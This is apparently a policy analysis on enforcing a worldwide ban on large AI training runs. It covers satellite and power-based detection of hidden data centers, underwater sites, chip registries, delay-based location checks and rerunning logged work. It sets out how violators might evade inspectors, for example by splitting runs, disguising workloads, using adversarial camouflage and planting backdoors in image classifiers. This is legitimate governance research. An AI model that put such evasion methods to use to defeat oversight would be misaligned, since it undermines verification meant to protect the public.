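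The MIRI draft answers most of these questions for a ban by providing for inspectors, an Executive Council and, as a last resort, military force. Yudkowsky was right that the details would be frightening, but people could carry them out. His questions show that a halt needs force behind it, but not that it needs a superhuman AI.

A ban is also simpler than Critch's immune system in that it doesn't require a program that can recognize rogue AI. Someone in the same discussion worried that any such program would be so complex, and need such frequent updates, that the rogue AI could hack it. Inspectors enforcing a compute threshold look for chips, cooling and power lines rather than judging whether software has bad intentions, and they can visit a site to check a suspicious reading.

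However, splitting up the work among more states makes it less likely that all of them will do their part. If ten states were needed and each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing its part, all ten would do so only about a third of the time. With three states, the figure is 73 percent. The concentration of chip-making in a few companies therefore matters a great deal to a pivotal process, because it lets a small group of states do much of the work. It doesn't help much with chips already in a country that refuses to take part.

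### What MIRI changed its mind about

Yudkowsky's own organization, MIRI, now proposes enforcement by states. In March 2023, less than a year after *AGI Ruin*, he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI began shifting toward policy and communications in mid-2023, according to its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI states that its objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

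MIRI's change of position could be read as an admission that its old argument was wrong. In its January 2024 update, MIRI writes that the difficulties of enacting and effectively enforcing an international agreement had seemed so obvious that until recently it had "much more hope" in a solution through aligned AI. It says it changed its view because it had lost some hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both points and qualifies its new hope about governments with the words "relatively speaking".

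Neither reason counts against the claim that a powerful AI can't be safe by being weak, and growing pessimism about alignment makes that claim more worrying. The change of strategy reflected a new estimate of what governments might be willing to do, not a discovery about enforcement technology, so it isn't by itself evidence that inspectors could find a hidden data center. MIRI still called such policy efforts very unlikely to save anyone, and preferred them because every other plan looked worse.

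So MIRI dropped the political premise that governments won't act, and without it the conclusion has to change. Nobody can consistently hold that only a superhuman AI could enforce a halt and also draft a treaty for inspectors to enforce. The remaining argument is that if governments won't act, stopping everyone takes an AI powerful enough to act without them. That is reasonable, but it barely applies to a ban backed by the main powers, unless one of them refuses to join.

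### Where the four tasks test the argument

The argument assumes that weaker and weaker developers will become able to build dangerous AI. Finding hidden compute could help an enforcer live with that trend, but only as long as dangerous projects stay large enough to find. The argument also assumes that existing means are not enough. If governments hold back because they lack proof, however, better evidence from attribution could move them to act without new powers.

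Interdiction is a test of the premise that enforcement requires cognition people lack, especially when the enforcer has to break into a defended network within days. The premise that stopping everyone takes one enormous act, such as burning all GPUs, seems least exaggerated when a nuclear-armed state refuses to comply, so coercion is the a test of that premise. The premise that an AI this powerful can't be made safe by keeping it weak matters only if one of these tasks requires such an AI.

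## Finding hidden data centers

An enforcer can only find a forbidden project if it leaves some trace outside its walls. AI chips need a building and a power supply, and they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. People and software can look for the building, the power supply and the heat, even though they can't see the chips through the roof.

### What shows from outside

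Cooling equipment is the best clue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, recognizes it in satellite images. Most modern AI data centers have rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the building. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones. Counting them gives an estimate of the electricity that the computers inside use:

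computer power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of it, although Epoch AI had used some of the same data to tune the model.

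Narrow tools can spot fans and apply a formula, but a person still has to check the results, because mistaking one kind of cooler for another can make them badly wrong. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Data centers also have backup generators, usually in a row along the building, and a substation nearby. A large hall with nothing around it but trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

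Satellites can also record the heat. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company's thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, show when a site's cooling starts up and its load rises. SatVu sells these images, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Software could compare successive images and flag roofs that have become warmer.

Electricity meter data could also help find data centers, because a training cluster runs around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night. A simple program could rank a utility's customers by how little their demand varies. But the utility would have to hand over its records, and they won't include power that a site generates for itself.

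Construction is the easiest thing to follow because it alters a large area over many months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by the builder Khazna with images of its site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that it hadn't finished the foundations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which gives software that looks for cleared land and new roofs plenty of time to detect them. A violator that moves into an existing building, as Norvale did with its cold store, leaves much less to see.

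### Large sites that nobody is hiding

Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, tried to train software to pick out data centers in images from the Landsat satellites. The most important result for a ban comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

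Four misses are a small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the classifier found. They also don't say how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal.

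Epoch AI's database shows what people can find with the same kind of images plus permits, news and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the first 13 sites, all in the United States, at about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten still use that outdated figure. By September 2026 the database covered 44 percent across 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. By 3 December Epoch AI's estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

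These percentages measure how much Epoch AI has cataloged, so the other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, and its coverage tripled in about a year as it looked at more sites. But its searches usually start from an announcement, a news story or an existing list, and Norvale won't announce a data center it wants to hide.

In a related criticism, the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction but not to finding data centers from scratch, because recent images are harder to get than old ones and a finished site doesn't change much. Getting images is mostly a problem for outside researchers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one picture of all the world's land, about 149 million square kilometers, would cost $2.2 billion. The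 cheapest images may not be sharp enough, but a coalition of states could afford better ones, has its own satellites and could leave out most of the desert. It would find it harder to tell what a building is than to see it.

### Where the signs fade

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what distinguishes sites of three sizes. The table's last column adds how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, if every chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

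| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it occurs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly very large buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 290 days |

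The largest of these sites would fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Its electricity use is less distinctive, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw 10 MW day and night, but there are few enough of them that inspectors could check each one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

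Inspectors could hardly compile a usable list of candidates for a 100-chip site. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, and such a load would not stand out among the millions of commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an enforcer can detect most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and far fewer below that. If a violator conceals a site, they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, by Clymer, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

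The true figure could also be worse. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on these buildings, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide anything. This design should become less common as chips produce more heat in less space.

Seismic and acoustic instruments can pick up compressors and fans, even underground, but only from nearby. This makes them more useful for confirming a suspicion the enforcer already has than for finding unknown sites.

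### The seabed as a hiding place

Some people fear that a state could hide a data center from ordinary satellite cameras by putting it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would work there and whether anyone would notice.

Power and cooling are not the obstacle to putting such a cluster on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which an undersea cable can easily carry, and the water would cool it. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land.

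But Natick had no GPUs, and nobody could repair its servers until the capsule was raised. A large training run needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many faults require someone to reseat a connector or clean an optical fiber. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could install many spares instead, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

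Once the cluster was running, an enforcer might well miss it. In most open coastal water, the heat would spread out too much to show at the surface, although it would show in calm shallows. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a sensor would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect them, which would usually put it inside the suspect's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

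Building and servicing the cluster would be much harder to hide. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay cables for this much power. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Software can compare radar images with the position signals that ships broadcast, as sanctions investigators already do, and flag a cable ship that has switched its signal off. Such software is another narrow tool, but it wouldn't reveal a cable laid before the monitoring began.

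Teague and colleagues think a data center is less likely to be hidden at sea than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, so their argument does not ease concern about hidden sites on land. It is also weaker for small clusters, since at Llama 3's rate a cluster of 1,000 chips would be interrupted only once every two days. But a violator of that size would gain little from going under water, because its site on land would already be hard to tell from a hospital.

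### How much computing stays out of sight

A site can break the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with far fewer chips than an enforcer can reliably detect. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 290 H100s reach the limit in 100 days, but satellite detection starts to fail somewhere below 10,000 H100s. Norvale's 1,200 chips would take 24 days at this speed, or just under ten with efficient 8-bit arithmetic. In either case, the enforcer could not count on satellites to find so few chips.

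A violator with just under 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, six times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. Satellites are therefore better suited to enforcing a much higher limit. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s and about 80 MW of power, which would be conspicuous unless the violator took great trouble to hide them.

The enforcer's position gets worse as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a violator that once needed 10,000 chips to reach it in a certain time will later need

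chips after t years = 10,000 ÷ gᵗ

Scher and colleagues cite a factor of three. A factor of six is a hypothetical faster pace.

| Years later | Chips needed if g = 3 | Chips needed if g = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 8 |

A project that once needed cooling towers fits into a shipping container after a little over four years at the slower pace, or about two years and seven months at the faster one. If the MIRI draft's limits on research held the factor to 1.3, this would take more than 17 years.

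Better chips also reduce the power and cooling that a given amount of computation needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that Chinese data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, the figures in Epoch AI's *Data centers* give 0.85 kilowatts. A violator denied the best chips and left with ones like Huawei's would therefore need about two and a half times as much power and cooling for the same computation, which would make its data centers easier to find.

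Developers can also split a training run among several sites. This is usually difficult because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, but Clark (2025) reported in his AI newsletter, *Import AI 398*, that Google DeepMind had found a way to make such training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that large runs would mostly stay in a few big data centers if they were legal, but that violators of a ban would spread theirs out. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large run, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

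Splitting a run doesn't always help the violator, because each site is another chance to get caught. If the enforcer has a chance p of finding each of n sites, and the chances are independent, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the enforcer has a 90 percent chance of finding a single site with 10,000 chips. If the violator instead uses ten sites of 1,000 chips, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery, the enforcer's chance of finding at least one is 40 percent. With a hundred sites of 100 chips, each with a 0.1 percent chance, it falls below 10 percent. Ten sites are safer for the violator than one only if each has less than about a 21 percent chance of discovery, and a hundred sites only if each has less than about 2.3 percent. The sites also have to communicate, and they probably share suppliers and staff, so finding one may lead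 the enforcer to others.

### A million buildings and twenty data centers

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 20 hidden data centers stand among a million ordinary buildings. An image classifier flags 95 percent of the data centers and 1 percent of the other buildings. The share of flagged sites that are real is

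share real = H × h ÷ (H × h + B × f)

where H is the number of hidden sites, h the hit rate, B the number of ordinary buildings and f the false-alarm rate. The classifier flags 19 data centers and about 10,000 other buildings, so only 0.2 percent of its alarms are real.

The enforcer then checks the flagged sites against electricity records, and the remaining sites against business records. Each check keeps 90 percent of the real data centers and 1 percent of the other sites.

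| Filters applied | Hidden sites left | Ordinary buildings left | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Images and electricity | 17 | 100 | 15% |
| Images, electricity and business records | 15 | 1 | 94% |

Three mediocre tools have cut an unmanageably long list down to one that people can act on. The enforcer may not need the business records, since inspectors could visit 117 buildings. But the filters have also removed four or five of the 20 data centers, and later filters can't restore them.

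The calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently, and they probably don't. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, but their own examples suggest otherwise. They list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets both among the buildings with the same chillers as a 1 MW data center and among those with the same steady demand for power. A working cold store has both because it needs constant cooling. If 30 percent of the falsely flagged buildings pass each later check instead of 1 percent, 900 ordinary buildings remain at the end, and the share of remaining buildings that are real sites falls from 94 percent to less than 2 percent.

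The filters may also miss the same sites, since a violator careful enough to defeat one will probably have thought about the others. An enforcer gains more from adding a check that fails for a different reason than from improving an existing one. For example, a data center disguised as a cold store could explain its chillers and steady power load, but checking whether it has customers could expose it. Chip counts and informants also help, because neither depends on what the building looks like.

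A 95 percent hit rate is also generous for small sites, since Clymer's classifier found none of the four in its sample. If the image filter caught only 20 percent, about three of the 20 data centers would go undetected by all three checks. An enforcer looking for small sites might do better to start with something other than images.

### Whether a general agent would see more

More intelligence can't recover information that the observations don't contain. Statistics gives an exact limit for any method of telling data centers from other buildings:

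hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d

The total variation distance, d, measures how different data centers and other buildings look in the available data. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if their appearances never overlap. If d is 0.05, an enforcer willing to wrongly flag 1 percent of the other buildings can find at most 6 percent of the data centers. This limit is the same whether a simple classifier or a superintelligence examines the data. For a container holding 100 chips, d is probably close to 0 in satellite images.

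Nobody knows how close today's classifiers come to the limit set by the available data, so a better classifier might find some sites that Clymer's missed. It wouldn't have to be an agent. Raising that limit requires new observations, such as sharper images, utility records or a site visit.

Violators can also attack the software that reads the images. One method is to place patterns that confuse object detectors in view of a satellite or drone. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, reports that such patterns may fool a detector but are easy to spot, so using one could draw attention to the site. The research that He (2026) cites in *The emerging AI battlespace* also covers backdoors, flaws that an attacker plants in a classifier during training so that it later misreads certain pictures. An enforcer can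 protect its training data, compare classifiers built by different teams, and have analysts check a random sample of the buildings the software did not flag. A general agent would be no safer if it relied on the same kind of neural network to read images, and fooling it would do more harm if it could act on what it saw.

General abilities are more useful for combining weak clues. In the illustration with 20 data centers, the odds that a randomly chosen building is one of them are 1 to 50,000. A single clue that is ten times as common among data centers as among other buildings raises the odds only to 1 to 5,000, but five independent clues of that strength raise them to 2 to 1. The clues might be an odd permit, a delivery of switchgear or a job advertisement, scattered through records that are in many languages and that no analyst has time to read.

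Epoch AI's researchers already work somewhat like this. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, found recently cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also use AI tools to search for permits and other documents. The strict reading of "narrow tools alone" excludes these tools because they are general models, even though people supervise them.

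A general agent could also choose which image to buy or record to request next without waiting for a person. This would save time on thousands of cases, but each case ends with an address that a person can check, and a purpose-built data center takes months to build before its first training run. Waiting for a person matters more when the chips are in an existing building, where 10,000 of them need only three days to pass the MIRI limit. Even there, an agent can be faster only if it has a clue to follow. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than hope to detect secret data centers, partly because a few factories are easier to watch than all the world's buildings.

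## Accounting for chips and checking how declared ones are used

An enforcer that can't search every building can count AI chips as they leave the factory and make each owner show where they went. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared nuclear material from one facility to the next and backs up the records with site visits, cameras and satellite images. For chips, the basic sum is

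missing chips = chips made − chips in declared facilities − chips proven destroyed

### Counting at the factory

Counting advanced AI chips is feasible because their production depends on a few companies. ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Inspectors at these companies' plants could log each chip at fabrication, testing and packaging, and other inspectors could log it again when it arrives at a declared facility.

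The companies' figures can also be checked against one another. If each AI chip needed six stacks of memory, for example, and the three memory makers had shipped six million stacks, nobody could have assembled more than a million chips, whatever the packaging plant reported.

Under the MIRI draft, a factory must stop production if inspectors can't track its output. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They add that even if someone could, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

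None of this requires much AI. The software is a database, and the hard part is getting inspectors into the plants. But an accurate count at the factory doesn't show who really receives the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, which could have counted them all correctly.

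### The missing million

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

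Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The table shows how many clusters each number of chips could fill.

| Group of chips | Number | Clusters of 1,000 | Clusters of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No owner among the companies traced | 4.5 million | 4,500 | 450 |
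| Probably unaccounted for | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| Smuggled into China, 2024–2025 | 450,000 | 450 | 45 |

The million unaccounted-for chips are a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster and of all hidden clusters together. Most of these chips may be in ordinary companies that nobody has asked, so the figure doesn't estimate how many secret data centers exist. The limit is also not very firm, because an error of 5 percent in the total of 20.2 million would raise or lower it by about a million. A chip with a known owner may also be somewhere other than where the owner's records place it, and smuggled chips often have a respectable first buyer.

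For a ban with a low limit, even a tenth of the million missing chips would be a serious problem. A violator with 290 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit in 100 days, so 100,000 missing chips of that quality could supply more than 300 violators. Counting new chips stops the hidden stock from growing, but it can't recover the chips already lost.

### Keeping track after the sale

A chip registry improves on these estimates because it records individual serial numbers. Norvale's 1,200 chips would be undetectable in a worldwide total with a margin of error of a million, but a registry would show that a reseller received those particular chips and no declared facility ever did. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Somebody still has to find out whether a missing entry means theft, breakage or a typing error. Writing off 1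 percent of 20.2 million chips as broken would remove about 200,000 from the registry, so inspectors should ask to see the broken chips.

Location verification lets the enforcer check an entry without a visit. The most promising version measures delay. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

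maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a software-only version of this check seems feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central registry.

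The main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location by answering from a computer in the permitted place. A ban also needs more precision than export controls, for which it's often enough to know that a chip isn't in China. Norvale's cold store might be across town from a declared facility, and a delay of a few milliseconds can't distinguish the two.

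Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the subject with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and these timed signals are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. GPS, video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software are not secure enough. His group simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. He still wants inspections as a follow-up, because a chip that appears to be in the wrong place needs further investigation.

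### American chip tracking in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring some of this for exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

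Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

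The requirement may turn out to be weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and made inspections optional. It also called the inspections "periodic", which doesn't rule out announcing them. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

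Meanwhile, Nvidia has acted on its own initiative. It said on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about half a percent of Epoch AI's total. The customer installs a program that reads data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that only the two newest chip generations can prove their identity cryptographically, and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed a timetable or how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any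 penalty for refusing.

These measures could help a future ban mainly by making tracking routine. They don't cover chips in American data centers or chips that China makes for itself, and a worldwide ban would have to cover both.

### Records and informants

Smugglers also leave traces in trade and payment records. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to divert it. Software could flag a new company whose first order is for 1,200 chips, or a buyer whose building has too small a power connection to run them. Banks use the same kind of anomaly detection against fraud. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence, and only two include detecting illegal chip trading, so these methods may deserve more attention.

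More alerts help only if somebody can follow them up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, as extremely constrained. An agency with so few resources would gain more from another hundred investigators than from a better algorithm. A general agent might do some of the investigators' desk work, but a supervised general model could do much of it too, and people would still have to inspect warehouses in person.

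Informants can reveal information that isn't in any record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The first two need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person decides independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does follows the same formula as the chance of finding at least one of several hidden sites.

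| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

The right-hand column is closer to a state project that picks its staff for loyalty and threatens their families. A project's small size makes it harder to expose, just as it makes it harder to see from above. Unlike image classifiers, people respond to incentives, so offering asylum or a large reward makes each person more likely to report.

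Interviewers can ask several employees the same questions separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse them. In all of these methods, people interpret the leads that software produces.

| Method | Work for software | Decision for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Match serial numbers | Whether a missing chip is stolen, broken or misrecorded |
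| Location checks | Time replies, flag misplaced chips | Whether to inspect or search |
| Trade and payment records | Rank unusual orders | Which orders to investigate |
| Whistleblowers | Provide a secure channel | Whether to report, and whether to believe the report |
| Interviews | Transcribe answers, search for discrepancies | What to ask, and who is lying |

### What the declared chips are doing

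A violator who can't hide its chips may hide the training run instead. It could register a data center, say that the chips are answering customers' questions, and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors can respond with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs everything its chips do, inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

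A run of a given size is harder to detect in a larger data center. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours. That is 7.9 percent of a year's work for a site with 1,000 chips but only 0.08 percent for one with 100,000. A power meter and a rough model of expected consumption are unlikely to expose a discrepancy that small. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold doesn't by itself weaken monitoring, since inspectors monitor each chip individually. That holds if inspectors do monitor each chip, but a lower threshold makes their job much harder if they rely on a site's totals.

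Power readings are more informative when sensors measure each chip separately. Training tends to repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication thousands of times, while the load from answering customers' questions varies with demand. A classifier can learn the difference from labeled examples, which makes it a narrow tool in the strict sense. But an operator can add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern, and Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use to be difficult against a determined state. They think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would let them record correctly labeled examples on the same machines. Research is at an early stage, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) took its measurements on a single Nvidia H200.

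Network traffic is harder to disguise. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that stores only a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data) of the traffic entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors learn almost nothing from the hash itself, but if they later ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce declared work that matches that hour's hash.

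Inspectors could also restrict the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. Suppose the outside connection carries 4 megabytes per second, enough for roughly a million word fragments of text. To train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups, each group would have to send about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step, which would take 14 hours. Google DeepMind reportedly cut bandwidth needs a hundredfold, which would shorten this to about eight minutes and make the restriction weaker. A group of 128 chips could also pass 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, so inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would need smaller groups or an additional check.

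### Running the work again

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the idea to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Scher and Thiergart build on it, as do Baker and colleagues. During training, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals and immediately gives the inspectors a hash of each copy, so that it can't swap in different copies later. The inspectors choose some intervals at random. In a data center that both sides trust, they load the weights from the start of each chosen interval, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

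They don't have to repeat much. If a forbidden run takes up a share x of the logged work, and rerunning a false entry always exposes it, then

entries to check for a 95 percent chance of detection = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − x)

This comes to 37 equal-sized entries for the 1,000-chip site and about 3,800 for the 100,000-chip site. If each entry covered one minute of work by 100 chips, a trusted cluster of 100 chips could repeat all 3,800 in under three days.

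A rerun may not always expose a false entry. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a violator can try to hide within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to defeat the rerun as an unsolved problem. For example, an operator might encode ordinary text as weather measurements and train a language model on it. The rerun would match because the declared code really did run.

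Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet either. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed suitable network taps, sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and the trusted clusters themselves as things still to be developed, or at least found among existing products. They expected that a violator could get around the checks on and beside the chips until that work was much further along. A guard processor sits beside an AI chip and saves snapshots of its memory. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten described the solutions for monitoring declared chips as proposed but not finalized.

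Inspectors can do a lot without any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Permanent staff would help fill that gap. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so a hypothetical 1,000 declared facilities with one post each would need about 5,000 inspectors, which the United States and China could easily afford. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off. Poor tools therefore make a ban more expensive for legitimate users, and so harder to agree on, but the enforcer can still stop suspicious work.

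### Deciding what research is forbidden

Under a compute threshold, inspectors can mostly ignore a run's purpose, because any run above the limit is illegal. The MIRI draft's exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars bring back some questions about purpose, and its restrictions on research raise many more. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. No sensor can detect either property, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly does not address which workloads a treaty should allow or whether the declared ones comply.

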